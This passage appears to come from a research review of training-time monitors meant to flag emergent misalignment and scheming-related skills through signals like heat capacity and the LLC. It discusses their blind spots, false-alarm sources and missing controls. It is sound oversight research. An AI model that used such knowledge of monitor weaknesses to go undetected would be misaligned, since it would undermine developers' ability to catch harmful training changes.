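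Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions, in which fluctuations grow as the minimum that holds the network in place gradually flattens. In a first-order transition, the network jumps to a different minimum, while the old one may be as steep as before. According to the post, such jumps need not give any warning in general, although a monitor may detect the beginning of some of them.

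The signal worked on transitions in simple linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. The post reports that it needed almost no tuning. But nearly all of these were known transitions whose timing the researchers could check directly. Looking for a spike near an event they had already located is easier than deciding whether a spike in an ordinary run means anything.

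A reader of the post doubted that the signal is specific to sudden transitions. If a model learns a skill gradually, its losses on the relevant inputs should also begin to move together, and one eigenvalue would still come to dominate. That might help someone who also wants to catch gradual changes, but it would cause more alarms. Larger fluctuations in the losses, perhaps from a higher learning rate, would likely cause false alarms too. If every loss fluctuated twice as much, each eigenvalue would be four times as large and their variance 16 times as large, even though the pattern of fluctuations had not changed.

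Choosing the probe inputs may be the hardest problem. The same reader asked how anyone could choose a set that represents every skill related to scheming. The post acknowledges that every method of this kind has this difficulty. A small random sample was enough for the simple datasets in these experiments, but according to the post, this probably won't hold for larger models. Choosing probes intelligently requires some idea of what to look for, which brings back much of the specification the method was meant to avoid.

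### Harmless changes of the same size

The main experiments in these studies do not compare the change of interest with a harmless change to training of the same size. Without that comparison, a rise in the LLC or the heat capacity might reflect how much the network is changing rather than whether it is learning something new.

Schreiber and Goldstein's secure twins come closest, since they match the insecure models in type of task and length of training. But the researchers compared only what the models wrote. They did not test whether an internal signal stayed quiet in the secure runs, or check that the secure and insecure runs had moved the weights equally far. The extreme-sports experiment by Nghiem and colleagues did test an internal signal on harmless training, but did not match the amount of drift. Their monitor also relied on labelled examples of the danger, so a monitor without them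 may not have the same low false-alarm rate.
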